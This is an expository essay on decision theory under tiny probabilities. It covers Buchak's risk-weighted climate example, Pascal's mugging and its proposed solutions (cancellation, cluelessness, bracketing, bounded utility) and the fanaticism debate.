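These calculations weight each outcome by its probability. Lara Buchak, a philosopher and decision theorist, thinks that rational people may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) applies this idea to a choice between unlimited and limited emissions. With unlimited emissions, future people have a utility of −10,000 if the planet warms by six degrees, which has a 5% chance of happening, and 500 if it doesn't. Limiting emissions reduces the chance of that warming to 1%, but future people then have a utility of 0 if the warming doesn't happen.

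When a policy has two possible outcomes, its risk-weighted value is the utility of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference in utility between the two, where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person could use r(p) = p^2.5, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes about 12% of the weight.

| Policy | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
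|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | −25 | −764 |
| Limited emissions | −100 | −248 |

Expected utility favours unlimited emissions, while the cautious weighting favours limits.

Buchak argues that nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so those choosing for them should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She does not claim that everyone must be this cautious. She compares the situation to driving passengers in a car with broken seat belts. The driver needs their permission to set off without repairing the belts, but not to repair them and arrive late. Future people might also complain that too much caution had left them poorer. Buchak's principle gives this complaint less weight than a complaint about too much risk, and she admits that she cannot fully explain the difference.

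Both policies in her example carry a risk of disaster. The same method can include a disaster that the emissions limits themselves might cause, such as economic collapse. Suppose collapse would also have a utility of −10,000. With the cautious weighting, limiting emissions remains better as long as its total chance of disaster, through warming or collapse, is below about 3.1%. Under expected utility, that total must be below 0.25%. Risk weighting can therefore justify a precaution with more dangerous side effects than expected utility can.

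It treats equally bad and equally likely disasters the same. If both policies had a 5% chance of disaster, the disasters would cancel, and unlimited emissions would rank higher under either method because they offer a utility of 500 instead of 0 when no disaster happens. If the disasters were infinitely bad, both policies would have a value of −∞ under any weighting that gave the disasters some weight.

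Buchak leaves open how to choose when the probabilities are imprecise. She suggests that if every model gives a bad scenario at least some minimum probability, precaution may be the best choice under all of them. This works when the models agree about what would cause disaster, but it helps less when one model predicts disaster from emissions and another predicts it from cutting emissions.

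## The mugger who promises any reward

Scientists and economists can study how emissions or emissions cuts might lead to disaster. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a gamble in which there is little to study except a stranger's word. In this short dialogue, a mugger stops a fictional Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet, but he has forgotten to bring a gun, so he has to persuade Pascal to hand over the wallet.

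The mugger offers to come back the next day with double the money in Pascal's wallet, then raises the offer to ten times as much. Pascal refuses both offers and puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, which would be 20,000 livres, since the wallet holds 10. Pascal replies that the chance of getting that much is far lower, because he doubts the man has it. This is sensible, because bigger promises are usually harder to keep and so less likely to be kept.

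The mugger gets around it by asking for the probability before he names the reward. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic that can provide any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has this magic and will use it to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000 and does not care about risk or delay. Measured in happy days, the expected utilities are:

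- Hand over the wallet: (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99
- Keep the wallet: 0

Pascal hands over his wallet. He has told the mugger that criticisms of his wager have made him doubt infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". Duncan's large finite prize doesn't avoid this problem, because the mugger also offers a large finite prize.

### The difference that remains

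The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the original version, from Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. He says that our world is a simulation, and that unless he gets five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

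Yudkowsky chose 3↑↑↑↑3 as the number of victims because a short computer program can describe it. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer programs to describe. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks, so Pascal's sensible answer about the 20,000 livres fails for an agent that reasons this way.

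Yudkowsky thinks the many-gods objection deals easily with the original wager, because there is "a Zeus for every Allah" and the infinite stakes are all the same size. (Strictly, equal infinities produce a tie or an undefined sum, not cancellation.) Finite stakes are harder to deal with. A person would probably laugh at the mugger, but Yudkowsky imagines an AI that calculates every probability instead of dismissing some as too small to matter. Unless the probabilities of the rival scenarios cancelled exactly, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine what the AI did. Yudkowsky offered no solution, though he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

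The most obvious source of such a difference is what the mugger says. When one reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay would make the deaths more likely rather than less, another answered that the mugger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Bostrom's mugger likewise tells Pascal that a mugger's word isn't conclusive but must count for a little.

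Let p be the probability that Pascal receives the reward if he pays, and q the probability that he receives it if he refuses. As with the two opposed gods, paying is better only if p − q is greater than the cost divided by the reward. The table shows how small this difference is if the wallet is worth one happy day and p is 10⁻¹⁶.

| Promised reward (happy days) | Difference needed to justify paying | As a share of p |
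|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁻²¹ | 0.001% |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000001% |

With Bostrom's figures, Pascal can keep his wallet if q is within 1% of p. That margin is fairly wide, but the mugger can shrink it by promising a larger reward.

### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal refuses to give a probability before he knows the reward. Instead he offers a formula, in which the chance of receiving x promised days is 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected gain from any promise is then less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ, which makes the total expected gain a few billionths of a day.

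The mugger then introduces his Boss and says that, whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ others like him silently promise the same. This cancels Pascal's factor of 1/2ˣ. Each very large promise now adds almost a millionth of a day to the total, which grows without limit because there are infinitely many possible promises. Pascal divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so absurd, but it is still unlimited. He could choose a formula that falls faster, but his only reason would be to avoid paying, and the mugger complains that this is ad hoc.

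The St Petersburg game also has an unlimited expected value, but somebody has to provide a coin and show that they can pay. The mugger needs to do neither, and the problem arises even without him. Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger in a stadium might secretly have the powers he claims. By the same reasoning, Pascal should keep walking up to people and giving them his wallet.

At this point in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a Stranger steps out of the shadows. He asks Pascal to suppose that he refuses, and that one of the mugger's companions then gives him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but so is his own offer. If the two rewards are equally likely, the expected utilities become:

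- Hand over the wallet: 100 − 1 = 99
- Keep the wallet: 100

The two rewards cancel in the strict sense, so the choice depends only on the 10 livres. Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once a person has included it in the calculation. The mugger's trick is to make remote rewards for paying salient while leaving out those for refusing.

This answer requires only that each remote outcome of paying have a counterpart among the outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and value. For example, if Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink. If he keeps it, it might grow wings and land in his own. A whole series of remote rewards can be matched one to one with another series in the same way. Outlandish events need not all be equally probable. Pascal suggests that they might be, but the Stranger points out that two independent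 miracles together are less probable than either one alone.

### Small risks without a partner

Some philosophers would ignore any probability as small as one in 10 quadrillion. Hiller and Hasan reject this rule. They think Pascal can disregard the mugger's reward, whatever its probability, because an equally probable outcome on the other side offsets it. They would still count a tiny risk that has no such offset.

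Their mugger objects that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. He might be about to knock Pascal out, but the chance that he will do so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. Someone who ignored all tiny probabilities would ignore each of these and stay put. Pairing gives a better answer. At each of those moments, an attack is more likely if Pascal stays than if he moves away, so the risks don't cancel and he should step back.

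Hiller and Hasan treat climate harm similarly. A single car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a slight chance of making it better. Making it worse is more likely, so the two chances do not cancel, and there is a reason to avoid frivolous drives. Pascal still drives to work because he thinks the benefits outweigh the expected harm. This fits Rendall's reasoning about catastrophes, since in both cases knowledge of a causal mechanism prevents cancellation.

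### What the mugger's word is worth

The two possible rewards don't cancel if the mugger's promise makes a reward for paying more likely than a reward for refusing. Hiller and Hasan reply that the promise is evidence against his having the power to keep it. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's 10 livres, whereas swindlers often try to get other people's money. Suppose Pascal put the probability that the mugger had such powers at 10⁻¹⁶ before hearing the offer, and that someone with them would be a tenth as likely as an ordinary person to make it. After hearing the offer, he should lower the probability to about 10⁻¹⁷.

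A comment on Yudkowsky's post supports this conclusion. If the mugger has inhuman powers, what we know about people keeping their word may not apply to him. If he doesn't, he began the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit, and nobody should trust him.

This is a good reason to doubt the powers, but Pascal's choice depends on whether paying makes the reward more likely than refusing does. Suppose the probability that the mugger has the powers has fallen to 10⁻¹⁷, and that someone who had them would reward Pascal with probability 60% if he paid and 40% if he refused. The difference between p and q is then 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplied by 10¹⁸ happy days, this gives an expected gain of two happy days, so Pascal should pay even though the mugger's behaviour has made the powers ten times less likely.

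Hiller and Hasan therefore also need to show that a being with such powers would be about as likely to reward refusal. They say that Pascal's chance of bliss is no lower if he keeps his wallet, and this has some plausibility. A being with no use for money might be testing Pascal's judgement and reward him for refusing, much as the sceptic-favouring god rewards respect for evidence. But most people would still guess that someone who says "pay me and I will reward you" is a little more likely to reward payment. With a reward of 10¹⁸ days, Pascal should pay only if the chance that such a being rewards payment exceeds the chance that it rewards refusal by more than 10 percentage points. If the mugger promises ten times as much, that threshold falls to one point.

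### How closely must the possibilities match?

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a modern pub and replaces magic with more ordinary risks. The mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint of beer. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery also makes vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the story about the brewery a probability of one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. If humanity survives, 10 quadrillion people may live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He is 99% sure that something else will wipe out humanity later, which reduces the expected gain to a tenth of a life, but he still buys the beer.

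The mugger then tells him that every choice carries a risk like this. For example, if Pascal drives to the one of two grocery shops that is near an important diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty, and a nuclear war might follow. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make a future leader more impulsive. He says the risks will balance out and leave him free to choose the shop he prefers. When pressed, he admits that they may not be exactly equal but thinks he should treat them as if they were. The mugger replies that even the smallest difference makes one action better than the other.

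Balfour's mugger is right about this pair of stories. An envoy and a box of orange packaging have nothing in common except that each might contribute to a war, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two risks were equal. A symmetrical counterpart to the envoy story would have the same envoy driving to the other shop, but the location of the building makes that less likely. Hiller and Hasan say their answer works against Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical. They believe some are, but do not show which.

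In the original alley scene, the Stranger allows that some remote possibilities may be more likely than others. He claims only that Pascal has no reason to give one group of possibilities a higher total expected value than the other, and he concedes that if the totals differ, perhaps Pascal should pay. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why having no reason to rank the two totals makes them equal.

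How much Pascal has to show depends on what he wants to prove. The mugger claims that rationality requires Pascal to pay, so the mugger must give a reason to think p is larger than q. His promise is at least an apparent reason. Pascal can defeat the claim by showing that nobody can tell which probability is larger. This reply resembles Duncan's modest objection about the gods. To show that he ought to keep the wallet because the rewards cancel, Pascal needs an argument that p and q are equal, or close enough that the wallet's value decides the matter.

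He is also likely to make mistakes in estimating probabilities as small as these. A chance of 10⁻¹⁶ makes Bostrom's offer worth 100 happy days, while a chance of 10⁻¹⁹ makes it worth a tenth of a day. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, considers whether Pascal could protect himself by planning for such errors. In a simple model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal cannot tell them apart, so the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers a reward that looks 50% better than a fair deal by Pascal's own estimate:

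- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. The offer is really worth about 0.75 days, so he should refuse.
- If Pascal guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. The offer is really worth about 7,500 days, so he should accept.

Pascal should therefore turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. In a more realistic model, he should divide a probability estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225 to allow for error. He would then refuse an offer that seems to be worth 100 times its cost, but he would still accept one that seems to be worth 1,000 times its cost. A mugger can therefore still succeed by promising a larger reward.

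### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains when remote possibilities should balance. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, which affects who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children might have a murderous dictator among their descendants. But not helping could have the same result, and no evidence makes either story more likely. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness. Every story about helping has an exact counterpart about not helping, and she argues that a person should give the two equal probability.

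Greaves claims that the effects cancel in expected value, because a person has no more reason to expect a good total from one choice than from the other. The actual effects need not cancel. If each of many effects makes the world better or worse by one unit at random, the total is typically about 80 units away from zero after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million.

Her argument needs a restricted version of the principle of indifference, and she admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction. She relies on the judgement that the principle clearly applies to mirror-image stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

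In complex cluelessness, a person has some reasons to expect better remote effects from one choice, other reasons to expect better effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life also affects population size, perhaps for generations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, even a restricted principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

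Without a mugger, the case looks simple. A stranger in a stadium might have magic powers and reward people who give him their wallets, or he might reward people who walk past, though gratitude may make the first a little more likely. A mugger's promise makes the case look more complex. People sometimes keep their promises, which is a reason to pay. But swindlers lie, and a being with great powers would not need the money, which are reasons to doubt that paying helps. If nobody can weigh these considerations precisely, the probabilities of a reward for paying (p) and for not paying (q) may be impossible to compare, in which case the rewards do not cancel.

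Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if a choice changes its probability in a definite direction, even if the effect remains extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks the mugger's promise makes p slightly larger than q therefore has to include the difference, however small.

Hájek and Jackson also consider muggers who might inflict many days of misery on people who hand over their wallets. They find it hard to see how the total would turn out once all these possibilities are included, a more cautious conclusion than Hiller and Hasan's claim that the possibilities balance exactly.

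### Bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside, or "bracketing", the consequences that a person cannot compare and deciding based on the rest, without claiming that the unknown effects are equal. In their example, a donor chooses between bed nets and a charity that grants wishes to very ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with the wish but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 with the nets, because saving lives may increase the population.

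| | Value for the child | Expected value for future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals do not determine which donation is better, because 6 is between −60 and 15. Bracketing sets aside future generations, and the nets are then better by 10 to 1.

Kollin and colleagues do not apply their method to the mugger, but it can be extended to him. They suggest treating short episodes of a person's life as separate beneficiaries, which separates Pascal on the night of the mugging from Pascal in his later days of bliss. Suppose p and q can each be anything from 0 to 10⁻¹⁵. The advantage of paying is then anywhere from −1,001 to 999 happy days. If Pascal brackets the bliss because he cannot compare his chances of receiving it, only the wallet remains, and he should keep it. Cancellation gives the same result but requires p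 and q to be equal. If he is confident that p exceeds q by enough to outweigh the wallet, however, he cannot bracket the bliss and should pay.

Bracketing also differs from ignoring small probabilities, because it depends on whether a person can compare the consequences, not on how likely they are. In the bed-net example, the chance that resources run out is at least 0.3, and the donor still sets future generations aside.

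Brian Hedden argues against principles of this kind because, in his view, options can be impossible to compare without being tied. A small extra reason for one option, like the free coffee that came with a raffle ticket, then need not settle the choice, "for there was no tie to be broken". Kollin and colleagues reply that his argument assumes a particular view of how reasons combine. On their simpler version of bracketing, if it is unclear which option is better for someone, that person's welfare provides no reason for or against either. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and people who find Hedden's view of reasons convincing may well reject it.

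That simpler version, called bottom-up bracketing, has a serious cost. It considers beneficiaries one at a time and removes each one for whom the comparison is unclear. Suppose it is completely unclear which of two states of the world is real:

| | State 1: Ann, Ben, Cara | Total | State 2: Ann, Ben, Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

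Option B has the higher total in both states. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so the rule excludes them from the comparison and recommends option A because it is better for Ann. A forum essay called *Bottom-Up Bracketing* nevertheless defends this version as a person-centred response to cluelessness. Kollin and colleagues prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. This version recommends option B because it is clearly better for the three people together.

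Both versions can rank one option above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first. A person with such preferences might pay for a series of exchanges and end up worse off, though Kollin and colleagues describe a way of planning ahead that avoids this. The debate is still at an early stage. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, has argued that our evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions do more good overall. According to the announcement of a *Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, this argument has had little public response and no definitive critique.

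### Other ways out

Another way to stop the mugger is to put an upper limit on utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any reward is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. The drawback is that outcomes already close to the limit can hardly improve, so saving another billion lives might add almost nothing.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is simpler, but any threshold seems arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how people describe the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* notes that a one-in-100 chance of an existential catastrophe per century is also about a one-in-5-billion chance per minute. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Petra Kosonen that people who ignore small probabilities can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

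A threshold can also rule out gambles that seem worth taking. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek imagines a warlord who, in exchange for pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would take this gamble but refuse a mugger who promised to save a quadrillion people by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value, because snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, while magic does not. Kaczmarek would let people ignore outlandish possibilities, those that occur only in theories of the world they hardly believe. This rule works against the Seventh Dimension, but less clearly against Balfour's envoy, who breaks no law of nature.

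The remaining response is to accept that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a certain but smaller good. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. It implies, for instance, that some finite benefit is so large that a one-in-10,000 chance of it is better than certainly saving 1,000 lives. Many people find this absurd, but rejecting fanaticism also has problems. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can reject it in full generality without giving up one of three plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

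Accepting fanaticism does not settle whether to pay the mugger. A fanatic should give up a wallet for any increase, however small, in the chance of bliss, if the bliss is great enough. But if refusing offers the same chance, paying doesn't increase it, and even a fanatic should keep the wallet.
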